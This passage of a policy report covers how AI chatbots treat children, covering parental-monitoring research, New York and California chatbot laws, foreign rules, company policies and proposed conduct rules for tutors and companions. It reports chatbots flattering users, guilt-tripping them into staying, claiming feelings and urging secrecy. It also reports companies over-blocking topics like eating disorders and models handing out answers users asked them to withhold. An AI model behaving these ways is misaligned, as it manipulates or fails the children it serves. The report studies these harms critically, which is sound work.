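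In a companion study of 1,186 Swedish 14-year-olds, published the same year, Kerr and Stattin found that teenagers who felt controlled were less well adjusted. Parents' rules were associated with better adjustment only after the researchers statistically accounted for that feeling. This fits the painting experiment, in which limits did less harm when they came with a reason.

Good behaviour may lead teenagers to disclose more, rather than the other way round, because those who have done nothing wrong have less to hide. In a 2010 study, Kerr, Stattin and William Burk tested this by following 938 pupils for two years. Disclosure predicted later changes in delinquency, but parents' questions and rules did not. This makes their interpretation more convincing, although a third factor, such as a warm relationship, could still produce both disclosure and good behaviour.

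Other researchers think that the reinterpretation understates parents' influence. Anne Fletcher and colleagues reported in 2004 that American parents who exerted more control knew more about their teenagers' lives, and that their teenagers had less problem behaviour. Rules can also prompt disclosure. A girl who has to say where she is going before she leaves the house may tick "I tell my parents" on a questionnaire, even though she tells them because of the rule. Robert Laird and colleagues found in 2010 that parents' questions seemed to help most with teenagers who spent a lot of time unsupervised. The evidence therefore favours asking teenagers questions and setting open rules over watching them in secret, and it doesn't favour leaving them alone.

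Surveillance can leave parents knowing less about their children. In a 2013 study of nearly 500 Dutch families by Skyler Hawk and colleagues, young teenagers who felt that their parents invaded their privacy became more secretive, and their parents ended up knowing less about them. Children also dislike monitoring software. Arup Kumar Ghosh and colleagues examined 736 children's reviews of parental control apps and found that 76% gave a single star. Contented children rarely write reviews, so this overstates the hostility, but teenagers will try to get round an app they hate.

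Chats with an AI are more sensitive than a location or a list of websites, because a child may use them to work out what she thinks. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child says parents' monitoring should be proportionate and follow the child's evolving capacities. It warns that tracking can stop a child from reaching a helpline or looking up something sensitive. It also says educational software violates children's rights when it records a child's activity and shares it with her parents without her knowledge or consent.

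A parent can reasonably sit beside a seven-year-old and read everything. Reading a 15-year-old's full transcripts is hard to justify without a specific worry, and an alert about serious danger protects her while intruding much less on her privacy. She should know beforehand what triggers the alert and who receives it. Secret alerts might catch more danger at first, but once she discovers them, she has good reason to take her worst problems to a product without alerts.

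Monitoring of this kind gives parents information their child did not choose to share, but the Swedish studies suggest that what children tell their parents themselves is more useful. An AI could help children do this. If a boy says he is failing chemistry and dreads his mother finding out, it could offer to help him work out how to tell her. She would then learn that he is failing and that he was willing to come to her about it.

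## What laws and company rules require of AI systems that talk with minors

The strictest American state laws, in New York and California, mostly list things that an AI system must not say or do to a child. They do not require a chatbot to help a boy tell his mother he is failing chemistry, for example. Congress has passed nothing comparable. By July 2026, twelve states had some kind of chatbot safety law, according to *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse).

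### What New York bans

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October 2026. The text is print B of the bill, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which became Chapter 368 of the 2026 laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). It gives a start date of 1 January 2027, but this could change. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will amend it the following year, and Bot Mutiny mentions a news report of a June start.

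The law forbids companies to offer minors any of twelve "unsafe AI companion features". Although the name refers to companions, the law covers any generative AI system that people talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". On a plain reading, this includes ChatGPT and an AI tutor for fractions. Hardly anyone defends some of the features, such as promoting suicide or producing sexual material. Banning the others affects how an AI can guide a child.

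A chatbot may not present itself, even by implication, as an authority figure or as someone with a personal or professional tie to the user. Saying "I'm your friend" is clearly illegal. Saying "I'm your tutor" may be too, since the January draft, New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), listed coaches and counsellors among the forbidden roles. A developer can easily write "This program can help you with fractions" instead, at no loss to the child.

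A related clause forbids chatbots from suggesting that they are real or fictional people. This would stop a companion from claiming to be lonely. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, reports that the sponsor complained in a memo about chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them. But the clause also seems to stop a history program from answering as Cleopatra, or a chatbot from playing a girl's friend so that she can practice an apology.

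The ban on outputs "framed as" personal opinions applies even when a child asks for one. If the boy whose friend left him out of the birthday party asks "What would you do?", the chatbot can't reply "I'd talk to him." It can still set out his options and give a reason for each, which is most of good coaching. But the ban covers only how the chatbot words its advice. "Talking to him is the best option" isn't obviously framed as an opinion, and it may influence the boy more because it sounds like a fact.

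Flattery and sycophancy are illegal too. The January draft banned them only where a chatbot put them ahead of the user's safety, but legislators later removed that condition without adding a definition. A chatbot should be safe telling the girl with the fractions that she checked 13.5 and saw it was too small, because that describes what she did. Saying "Brilliant!" for 7 × 8 probably isn't safe, and "Good work" after twenty minutes of effort is somewhere in between. The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and the law doesn't specify whether a violation is one message, one child or one product. A cautious company might therefore remove all praise.

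The secrecy clause bars a chatbot from encouraging children to hide their conversations with it, isolate themselves, or avoid help from professionals or appropriate adults. It doesn't require anyone to tell parents what their children said. A 14-year-old can still ask in private how he would know whether he is gay, and the chatbot may tell him that he can choose when to come out, because that doesn't encourage him to hide their conversations.

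The law places few limits on the methods apps use to keep children coming back. It bans optimising for engagement only when this overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails, so an ordinary daily streak is probably legal.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told LaCasse that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general can issue regulations to clarify this, but companies have only about nine weeks between the signing and the start date.

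### Noticing frustration and remembering last week

New York also bans unprompted questions or comments about a user's emotions that go beyond a direct response to what the user wrote. If the girl with the fractions gets three wrong answers in a row and starts typing random numbers, the tutor would probably break the law by writing "You seem frustrated", because she hasn't mentioned a feeling. If she types "I hate this", the tutor can respond to that.

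The tutor can also respond to her frustration without naming it, for example by writing "That's three tries. Do you want to see a similar problem solved?" This message is about her work, and it is arguably better help, since software that guesses feelings from typing will often be wrong. The ban matters more when a child is upset about something else. If a boy who usually writes full sentences answers everything with "idk" one evening, a good human tutor would ask whether something had happened, but a chatbot in New York would have to wait for him to bring it up.

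The memory clause is harder to interpret. A chatbot may not use information about a user's health or well-being, or "matters personal to the user", if it got that information from the user more than twelve hours ago or in any earlier session. Mistakes with fractions don't seem personal in the way an illness or a bereavement is, so a tutor could probably keep its estimate of what a pupil can do. But the law doesn't define "personal", and a company's lawyers might prefer that the tutor keep nothing from earlier lessons. The tutor would then have to work out the right level of help again each time, and couldn't show a child that she had needed fewer hints this week.

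If a girl tells her tutor that she has dyslexia, the tutor clearly can't use this the next day, even though it would be useful. Her school could probably enter it as a setting, because the clause covers only information acquired from the user. It is less clear whether the tutor could give a reminder such as "You wanted to be able to do these alone in Friday's test", because a child's own goal is fairly personal.

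The memory clause makes no exception for safety. The experts who reviewed Character.AI chats for Yu and colleagues worried about the same distress coming up week after week. On a literal reading, a system that looked for such a pattern in a child's earlier chats would break the law. Legislators probably didn't want that, and the attorney general's most important task is probably to clarify this point.

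### Exemptions that few tutors could use

New York exempts chatbots for customer service, for a business's internal use, and for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance". The last exemption applies only if the chatbot cannot respond on any topic outside its purpose. There is no exemption for education. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), a business lobby's memo on an earlier version of the bill, objected that it would therefore cover a school district's AI reading assistant.

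The makers of a maths tutor could restrict it to maths and argue that homework help is a kind of technical assistance. That would exempt the tutor from all twelve rules, including the ban on flattery. But a pupil who told the tutor that she wanted to hurt herself would be safer if it could respond, and a tutor that could respond might lose the exemption. Most developers would probably do better to follow the rules.

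Without an education exemption, a company can't avoid the rules on emotional manipulation by calling its product a tutor. This is good because children use general chatbots for homework and comfort on the same evening. An exemption would work better if it covered only specific functions, such as keeping a record of a pupil's maths.

### California's Adam's Law

California's SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. It became Chapter 190 of the state's 2026 laws on 10 September, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027.

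The final text (CalMatters, 2026) covers companion chatbots, which an earlier California law defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. This definition probably includes ChatGPT but not a tutor that discusses only fractions. The law exempts chatbots that universities provide for teaching, but not those that schools provide.

Companies that let children use their chatbots have to assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially changed one, and take reasonable measures to reduce those risks. They also have to take reasonable measures to prevent certain behaviour, including:

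- claiming to be sentient, human or capable of emotion
- simulating romantic interest in a child
- claiming to understand a child because of a special relationship with her
- encouraging her to rely on the chatbot for emotional support
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that she needs to return often
- telling her to hide her use or get around parental controls.

The rule on breaks covers many of the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found, such as "You're leaving already?", which discourages a child from stopping. The rule on returning often might also apply to a streak reminder, if a companion chatbot sent it.

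California also sets defaults that only a parent with a linked account can change. Push notifications are off, a session lasts at most an hour, and a child can spend at most two hours a day on a company's companion chatbots. These limits could cause trouble for older pupils. If ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, a 17-year-old who revises chemistry with it for two hours will reach the daily limit, and she can't extend it if her parents won't link an account.

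Memory of earlier conversations is off by default for children under 16, and companies can turn it on for older teenagers only with safeguards. Unlike New York, California makes exceptions for information that a chatbot needs to keep a child safe or to apply a user's preferences, including "educational settings". The exception for preferences would probably cover a pupil's level in fractions.

The two laws would therefore treat the same behaviour quite differently, assuming that the AI in question counts as a companion chatbot in California:

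| What the AI does | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Writes "You seem frustrated" unprompted | Probably illegal | Legal |
| Offers an easier step after three mistakes | Legal | Legal |
| Uses last week's fraction scores | Unclear | Probably legal |
| Mentions a bereavement from last week | Illegal | Off by default for under-16s |
| Says "I'd talk to him" when a child asks for advice | Illegal | Legal |
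| Says "I feel sad when you go" | Illegal | Illegal |
| Chats with a child for three hours in a day | Legal | Needs a parent's permission |

### Alerts and audits

California's rule on alerts requires a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm to either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. The company may notify the parent only if this doesn't risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child that it is notifying the parent. Children with linked accounts must also know in advance that such alerts are possible. These conditions address most concerns about secret monitoring, and they protect children whose parents are the danger.

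A separate section requires a company to notify a parent, if practicable, after it learns that a child has seriously harmed herself because of her conversations with its AI system. This section doesn't repeat the exception for dangerous parents. Courts may read the exception into it, but legislators could easily have included it here too.

Independent auditors will check whether companies follow the law. The first audits are due by 1 January 2029 or before a chatbot's first public release, whichever is later, and further audits are due every two years. The public will see only a high-level summary. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need an audit until 2032, a delay that probably covers most companies that specialise in AI companions.

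Families have more power to enforce the law in California than in New York. A Californian child who suffers actual harm can sue, though emotional harm has to amount to serious distress. New York's January draft also allowed private lawsuits, but the final law leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

### Two ideas that California dropped

An earlier version of Adam's Law, as it stood on 25 June, would have required a company's risk assessment to consider how risks differed "across age groups and developmental stages", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The Assembly amended the bill twice in August, and the final law requires an assessment for "child users", defined as anyone under 18. A company could therefore comply without considering whether a nine-year-old is more likely than a 17-year-old to believe that a chatbot misses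 her.

The June version also defined a reply as sycophantic if it validated a user's preferences mainly to increase engagement, or if increased engagement was its main effect. A reply was *excessively* sycophantic if it was likely to substantially subvert or impair the user's "autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". The final law instead bans excessive praise or flattery that is "disproportionate to the context".

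Under the final wording, telling the boy "Yes, you deserve better" about the birthday party may well be legal, because the reply contains little praise. The June definition came closer to the real problem, that the reply makes his decision for him. But a prosecutor would have struggled to prove how a reply was likely to affect a boy's judgement, whereas a jury can compare praise with the work it was given for. Legislators may have accepted a less accurate definition to get one that courts can apply.

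The phrase about autonomy remains in the law's definition of a *dark pattern*, a design choice that undermines a user's autonomy or decisions. However, the law bans dark patterns only in the safety features and controls it requires. For example, a company can't hide the parental controls behind several menus, but this clause doesn't stop its chatbot from undermining a child's judgement in conversation.

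### Rules in Australia and China

Australia mostly regulates the content chatbots produce. In September 2025 its eSafety Commissioner registered industry codes that took effect for AI chatbots in March 2026. They require companies to keep children away from sexual conversations and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and to check ages where a service allows such material. A companion that made a 13-year-old feel guilty about going to bed would not obviously break these codes. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s doesn't generally cover stand-alone chatbots.

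China's internet regulator has paid much more attention to the relationship between the user and the AI. Its December 2025 draft rules cover AI that imitates a human personality and interacts with people emotionally. They would prohibit companies from designing such services to replace social contact or create dependence. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use one for emotional companionship, and guardians could receive safety alerts, see summaries of use, block characters and limit time. Users would get a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. The rules in force may differ from the draft.

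One clause of the Chinese draft directly protects a child's self-regulation. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not obstruct her. This would prohibit even "Before you go, I want to say one more thing", the farewell that kept adults in the experiment chatting longest.

The Chinese draft would also require companies to assess users' emotions and dependence and to step in when they find a problem. New York's law, by contrast, restricts unprompted comments on feelings and the use of old information about well-being. China's approach could catch a teenager's distress earlier, but it would require a company to monitor her feelings closely, and the company could use what it learns to keep her chatting. The draft's summaries for guardians are also more intrusive than California's alerts, and could discourage a 16-year-old from asking about anything she wants to keep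 from her parents.

### Proving that a user is an adult

New York's restrictions apply to every user until the company has used an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor, so adults who decline to prove their age get the child's version. A company can accept a user's word that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult. It must offer more than one method of proving age, including one that either doesn't require government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must also delete the information afterwards.

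California relies mainly on an age signal that operating systems and app stores will pass to apps. If a company doesn't determine users' ages, it must apply the children's protections to everyone. The signal is less intrusive than a face scan, but it is only as accurate as the age someone entered on the device, so a ten-year-old using her father's old tablet may be treated as an adult.

ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) argues against checking every user's age. ITIF, a Washington think tank whose supporters include technology companies, says identity checks are intrusive and exclude adults without documents. It would prefer that parents mark a child's device once and that apps with age-restricted content check for the mark. California's approach is fairly similar. The mark would protect children well, but it would do very little for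 those whose parents don't set it.

ITIF also objects that many laws treat general chatbots as companions. ITIF is right that a shop's customer service bot poses little risk of emotional dependence. But its distinction between general-purpose chatbots and products designed to simulate relationships fits poorly with how children behave. The teenager in Texas, for example, asked ChatGPT for both practice questions and reassurance about his grades.

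ITIF's stronger argument is that vague duties to prevent harm lead companies to block too much. A company afraid of lawsuits may refuse to discuss eating disorders or sexuality, and a teenager who needs accurate information will look for it in less reliable sources. California partly guards against this by stating that its bans don't stop chatbots from giving children age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect or bullying.

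### What companies ask of their own models

OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in December 2025. There were four:

- Put teenagers' safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals.
- Promote real-world support, by encouraging offline relationships and trusted sources of help.
- Treat teenagers like teenagers, neither talking down to them nor treating them as adults.
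- Be transparent about what they can expect.

In practice, this meant avoiding romantic role-play with teenagers and not helping them hide unsafe behaviour from their parents. The third principle is closer to autonomy support than anything in the New York or California laws, because a model has to take a teenager's view seriously to follow it. None of the four principles covers when a model should hold back an answer so that a pupil can learn.

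OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, so the December wording may not reflect its current policy. Company rules are a weak safeguard in general, because companies can change them quickly and parents can't sue over a chatbot talking down to their child.

OpenAI decides who gets the teenage version of ChatGPT by predicting users' ages from signals such as how long an account has existed and when it is active. According to ITIF, an adult mistaken for a teenager can correct the error with a selfie. Parents who link their accounts can set quiet hours and turn off memory, and may get an alert if their child seems to be in acute distress, but they can't read the conversations. These controls predate California's law and resemble parts of it. Despite them, eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT hurts children and deceives adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts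 ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

Meta relies more on parents. ITIF reports that teenagers can't use Meta's AI characters unless a parent approves. This gives the decision to someone who knows the child, but a parent who has never seen the characters may approve them without much thought. Anthropic has required users of its own Claude apps to be at least 18, but allows other companies to build products for minors on its models if they add safeguards.

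### Keeping minors out

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and later reduced that limit. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with its characters, and the company soon added interactive fiction in which users choose what happens next. A story with set choices gives a character fewer chances to turn a conversation romantic or plead with a user to stay, but it is also less useful to a teenager who wants to describe a panic attack.

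California's law gives other companies a reason to bar children too. A company that does so must still determine users' ages and publicly explain its method, but it is exempt from the risk assessment, parental controls and audits. For a small company whose users are mostly adults, barring children may be the cheapest way to comply. The companies that keep serving teenagers may then be the large ones that can afford to comply and some that ignore the law.

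Some advocates want to make it compulsory to exclude minors from AI companions. The Youth AI Safety Institute wants nobody under 18 to use them, and the GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would ban minors from using them and require age verification. California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) would have kept children from any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of behaviour such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly out of concern that such broad restrictions might amount to a total ban. That concern was reasonable, since almost any language model can produce something harmful if a user tries hard enough.

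Supporters of a ban can reply that companies have had years to make companions safe, and that children shouldn't have to test whether they have succeeded. A ban is also much easier to explain than twelve clauses about tone and memory. Its main harm would be to teenagers who have nobody else to talk to.

New York's law doesn't ban any product, but it stops chatbots from claiming feelings, implying a relationship, volunteering concern or remembering what a child confided the day before. A chatbot with these limits can still answer questions but isn't much of a companion, so the law comes close to banning companions. This may be why James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, told Levy that the law is the strongest of its kind in the country, even though it doesn't exclude anyone.

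### Preventing harm and building self-direction

A chatbot that replies "24" when the ten-year-old types "just tell me" breaks neither law. It could do her homework every night and still comply, as long as it didn't flatter her or claim to enjoy the work. Legislators wrote these rules after teenagers died, so it makes sense that they focused on crises, sexual content and manipulation. But a child can be safe by these standards and still learn very little about managing her own work or feelings.

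A few rules protect a child's own decisions. California's rule on breaks and China's rule on leaving both support a child who has decided to stop. From 2028, California also requires companies to test their safety features with children and parents to see whether they can find and use them, so a 12-year-old may at least understand the limits on her account.

Other rules limit harm without giving a child practice at limiting it herself. When the software stops after two hours, she has no choice but to stop. California lets a parent raise the limit as she gets older, but nothing in the law prompts a parent to do so, and the default is the same at nine and at 17. A company could also let a teenager set her own lower limit and ask her at the end of the week whether it worked. Neither law requires or prevents this, though in New York the chatbot might have to avoid mentioning the reasons she gave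 last week.

A law requiring AI tutors to withdraw help at the right time would be hard to write. A beginner may need to see a full solution that would spoil the exercise for her classmate, so a ban on giving answers would hurt some of the children it was meant to help. A legislature could more easily require companies to publish what pupils can do after the help is withdrawn. California's audits won't show this, because they check whether a company has followed the law's safety rules.

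## Rules of conduct the evidence supports, and how to test them

The laws on AI for minors mostly cover harm, so developers have to work out when a tutor or companion should help a child and when it should wait. Much of the evidence they could use comes from studies of parents, whose relationship with a child is different from a chatbot's. For example, a child doesn't depend on a chatbot's affection, and a chatbot is available at all hours.

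### Do children treat a machine as an authority?

Young children often prefer to ask a voice assistant rather than a person about questions of fact. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 310 children aged four to six whom they would ask how fish breathe underwater, or why it rains. They could pick a voice assistant such as Alexa or a person, who was another child in the first experiment and a teacher in the second. Most picked the assistant in both experiments. The children then heard an explanation from each, one of which was circular, for example that fish breathe under the water and don't live on land. In the first experiment, children sided with the assistant about as often when its explanation was circular as when it was not.

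Haber and colleagues conclude that children often trust an assistant regardless of how good its explanation is. Their second experiment only partly supports this, because children sided with the assistant over the teacher more often when it had the better explanation. The comparison also favored the assistant, since each child chose the assistant they knew best, while the teacher was just a picture.

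Slightly older children will sometimes follow machines even when the machines are visibly wrong. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, had seven- to nine-year-olds match lines by length alongside a group of robots that gave obviously wrong answers. The children's scores fell from 87% to 75%, while adults resisted the robots' influence. A group of robots in the room probably exerts more pressure than one chatbot on a phone.

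This problem doesn't simply go away with age. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which older children were less inclined to see a machine as human-like but more inclined to trust its information. In the study's own workshop, 115 pupils aged 8 to 18 built chatbots, and those aged 10 to 13 made their bots sound more confident than the older pupils did. Some had their bots give wrong answers on purpose and still called them trustworthy, because the bots did what their makers intended. A ten-year-old who says she trusts her tutor may therefore mean only that it does what it was designed to do.

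Emotional authority is harder to judge. *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* (Langer, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95% of the 37 children studied, aged six to ten, said that an AI was not alive. But *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) cites a British survey in which 35% of 9- to 17-year-olds said that chatting with a chatbot felt like talking to a friend. The share was 50% among children with special educational needs or certain health conditions.

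Many teenagers can understand that nobody is there when they talk to a chatbot and still feel as if somebody is. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a systematic review, found this combination largely absent from studies of preschoolers, who are also the most likely to think that a chatbot is alive. Emotional dependency appeared mainly from the primary school years and romantic attachment only in adolescence, so small children and teenagers need protection from different things.

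Findings about guilt and conditional affection probably carry over least well to machines, because they depend on a child's need for her parents' love.

### Lost practice and constant availability

The case for leaving children some of the work carries over much better, because a child who copies an answer misses the practice no matter who supplied it. Qadir and Mumtaz (2026), in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, trace a similar problem to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on industrial automation. Automatic controls took over the routine work, so operators lost the practice they needed for when the controls failed. A child who copies answers to fraction problems from a chatbot is worse off than those operators, because she has not yet learned the skill.

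Even a fairly restrained helper can do a lot of harm if it is always available. Suppose a boy gets stuck 50 times a week. His father is around for ten of those times and takes over in half of them, or five times. A chatbot is there for all 50 and takes over in only a fifth, but that is ten times. Developers who compare only how readily their product and an average parent take over will miss this.

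More exposure may also deepen attachment. Neugnot-Cerioli describes a four-week experiment with adults in which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues varied how much an AI behaved like someone in a relationship with the user. The more relational versions produced growing signs of attachment, and people came to see them as companions rather than tools.

Availability also has an advantage. Parents often take over a task because they are short of time, such as when the school bus is about to leave. Software doesn't face that time pressure, so it can wait while a child tries a puzzle piece in six wrong places, if its developer designs it to.

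### What published guidance asks for

Neugnot-Cerioli, who works for an organisation called Everyone.AI, has written the most detailed proposal on how AI should behave with teenagers. It draws on consultations with experts and companies, a two-day workshop and a session at the Paris Peace Forum. Participants agreed on seven limits for AI that talks with anyone under 18:

- no sexual or romantic role-play
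- no encouragement of over-reliance or exclusivity, such as "only I understand you"
- no ambiguity about being a machine
- no systematic agreement that discourages a teenager from reflecting
- cautious replies when the system knows little about the situation
- clear routes to human help for self-harm and similar disclosures
- no tricks to keep a teenager from leaving.

They did not agree on how warm an AI should sound, whether it may say "I want to help", or whether a fictional character may describe physical sensations. They also did not settle whether the limits should cover general chatbots that teenagers use privately. That is a large gap, because most teenagers use general chatbots.

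Workshop participants compared pairs of replies that gave the same advice with different degrees of intimacy. In one example, a girl has fought with a jealous best friend. In the cooler reply, the AI suggests talking when both are calm and drafts what she could say. In the warmer one, it also says it went through the same thing at her age and asks her to report back so that "we'll plan what you send". Participants judged the warmer replies riskier, though the advice was sound in both. Their judgment is expert opinion, since no teenagers used the two versions and reported what they did next.

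The cooler reply doesn't support the girl's autonomy very well either. It contains a finished message for her to send, but no alternative and no question about what she wants from the friendship. This is a fair simplification because the reply was meant to isolate the effect of intimacy, but a developer who copied it would get a system that is polite but takes over from the user.

The American Psychological Association's June 2025 advisory on AI and adolescents also calls for limits on simulated relationships and warns that teenagers are less likely than adults to question a bot's accuracy and intentions. UNICEF's guidance on AI and children, updated in December 2025, covers all minors and gives more weight to including them in the benefits and design of AI. The two documents don't contradict each other outright, but a company that relies only on the APA's advisory may lock teenagers out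 of something useful, while UNICEF's guidance alone offers little help with wording a reply.

A sharper disagreement concerns human-like behaviour. KORA, a project that tests AI systems for child safety, ran simulated conversations with 32 models. Herlin reports in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* that how often a model pointed children to a trusted adult accounted for 77% of the variation in overall safety scores (R² = 0.77), while avoiding human-like talk accounted for 1%.

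The test was poorly suited to judging Neugnot-Cerioli's approach, although the result looks bad for it. Many of KORA's risks, such as privacy and dangerous advice, have little to do with attachment, and short conversations can't show an attachment forming. If the graders gave credit for mentioning a trusted adult, part of the first correlation comes from the scoring. In KORA's later test of 11 apps, resisting flattery was the best predictor and pointing to adults was a weaker one.

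### Nine rules

The rules below combine this guidance with the research on parents, tutors and companions. "Strong" means that several experiments agree, though they may not have involved both children and AI.

| Rule | When it applies | What the AI does | Evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a child who is on task alone | She is trying things, even wrong ones | Stays silent | Moderate, from observing parents | It takes a silently stuck child for a busy one |
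| Invite an attempt | She wants an answer before trying | Asks for a first try and accepts a guess | Moderate for older pupils, weak for beginners | A beginner has nothing to try |
| Give the least help that restores progress | She is stuck | Gives one step of help, then less next time | Strong against unlimited answers, weaker on the exact amount | Four useless hints in a row |
| Offer real choices | More than one option is acceptable | Offers two or three and respects her pick | Moderate, mostly correlational | The choice changes nothing |
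| Give reasons for limits | It refuses or stops something | States the true reason briefly | One small experiment, plus indirect support | The reason becomes a lecture |
| Claim no needs or feelings | Always | Talks about her situation, never its own | Weak on harm to minors, wide expert agreement | It sounds cold, so she stops confiding |
| Point back to people | A person could help more, or the problem keeps returning | Helps her choose whom to tell, and how | Weak, mostly expert opinion | It sends her to the person who is hurting her |
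| Direct firmly when there is danger | Someone may come to serious harm | Says plainly what to do now | Expert agreement, no trials with minors | It misses the danger, or panics at a joke |
| Say what adults can see | Before she confides, and when settings change | Explains who can read what, and what triggers an alert | Indirect, from research on monitoring | She hides the worst problems |

The rules conflict, so their order matters. Responding to danger comes first, so a tutor should not ask a child who has just mentioned taking pills to try a problem. The AI should always be honest about feelings and about what adults can see. The other rules depend on what the child can manage at that moment. If the system has to guess, it should prefer the reply that is easiest to undo. For example, it should hold back a full answer, which it can't retract, and add hints later if the child needs them.

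Leaving a child alone is probably the hardest rule for a chatbot to follow, because it normally replies whenever she speaks. Saha and colleagues found research on group work in which rapid prompts from an AI broke up the children's discussion.

Research on robots gives the rule on feelings some support. In *The Minds That Matter*, children rated a robot as intelligent and good to learn from when it was described as able to think, and as benevolent when it was described as having feelings. Children may therefore think well of a companion because it claims to care, even if it has done nothing to justify that.

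When a tutor gives its reasons, it should also admit doubt. Ozturk and colleagues cite a study in which learners adopted a chatbot's wrong answers less often when it expressed uncertainty. This is easy to do, but a tutor that hedges on simple questions such as 7 × 8 will soon teach a child to ignore its hedges.

The two rules about getting help depend on recognising which conversations and people are dangerous. Saha and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which even the best moderation system missed about one in three risky conversations between young people and AI. "Tell a trusted adult" can also be bad advice. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) examined 65 replies to children whose parent or relative might be harming them. About a quarter recommended a parent or relative without checking that this person was safe, and only 31% clearly pointed to someone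 not involved.

### A puzzle, a paragraph and a volleyball team

Here is how three children might get a controlling, a permissive or a supportive reply:

| Child | Controlling | Permissive | Supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A five-year-old doing a jigsaw on a talking tablet: "It won't go in!" | "Not there. Put it in the corner like I said, and then I'll be happy." | "That's fine! Put the pieces anywhere you like." | "That piece has a flat side. Where could a flat side go?" |
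| A ten-year-old who has to write a paragraph about zoos: "Write it for me" | "You have to do it yourself. Clever children don't cheat." | "Sure! Here's your paragraph", followed by the paragraph | "Your teacher wants to know what you think, so this one needs to come from you. Do you want to tell me one thing about zoos, or see an example about school uniforms first?" |
| A fifteen-year-old: "Should I quit volleyball?" | "No. You'd let everyone down and regret it." | "Follow your heart! Whatever you choose is right." | "That's your decision. What would you be glad to get away from, and what would you miss? You could leave now, finish the season, or ask for a few weeks off." |

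The tablet should have stayed silent while the boy was still turning the piece around, and it speaks only because he has complained. If the clue doesn't help, the tablet can light up two possible places and let him try them. A five-year-old can't follow much explanation, so most of the support has to be visual.

If a five-year-old doing a puzzle on a tablet starts crying and hits the screen, another clue will only give him more to cope with. The tablet could say, "This one's hard. Let's stop for now. Can you show Dad where it's stuck?" At that age, he still needs a person to help him calm down. He can choose later whether to finish the puzzle.

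Suppose the ten-year-old answers that zoos are bad because the cages are small. The tutor now has something to work with, so it should give less help. It could ask, "What would someone who likes zoos reply?", which leaves her to work out the argument herself. If she instead types "idk im so stupid and its due tomorrow", the tutor should give more help. It could write, "You don't need the whole paragraph yet. Try finishing this: 'Zoos are … because …'" This makes the task smaller without arguing about whether she is stupid or telling her that she is brilliant. If she still can't finish the sentence, the tutor should show her the uniform example, whether or not she asked for it.

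The fifteen-year-old needs less help with words and more room to disagree. She may reply that she likes the game but hates getting up at five for training. The AI can then point out that leaving the team and changing how often she trains are separate decisions. If she asks which is better, it can say that a few weeks off would be easier to reverse than quitting, and that it doesn't know how her coach would take the request. She remains free to quit. An AI that raises new questions every time she leans towards quitting is also controlling her, though more slowly.

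Now suppose she adds that the coach messages her late at night and has told her to keep the messages secret. The AI should treat this as a safety concern rather than a decision about volleyball, and say, "An adult coach shouldn't ask you to keep messages secret. Don't meet him alone, keep the messages, and tell an adult outside the team today. Who could you tell?" She still chooses whom to tell, but the AI should no longer present staying silent as a reasonable option. If the coach is her father, the AI should not tell her to talk to her parents, and should offer a helpline as well as another adult.

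With all three, ordinary distress calls for more help and fewer choices. Who should decide depends on their age. A parent can reasonably decide that the five-year-old has had enough of the tablet, but the fifteen-year-old should hear her parents' view of volleyball and then mostly decide for herself.

### How current systems score

A developer can test replies like these on simulated users before any child sees them. One language model plays the user, the system being tested responds, and another model grades the response against a list of criteria.

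In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models this way on six kinds of behaviour, with 500 messages for each. In the messages about learning, the user asks for guidance without the answer. A reply starts with ten points and loses seven for giving the final answer and four for asking no guiding questions, so a reply that does both scores zero. Typical replies explained everything and then stated the answer, even though the user had asked them not to.

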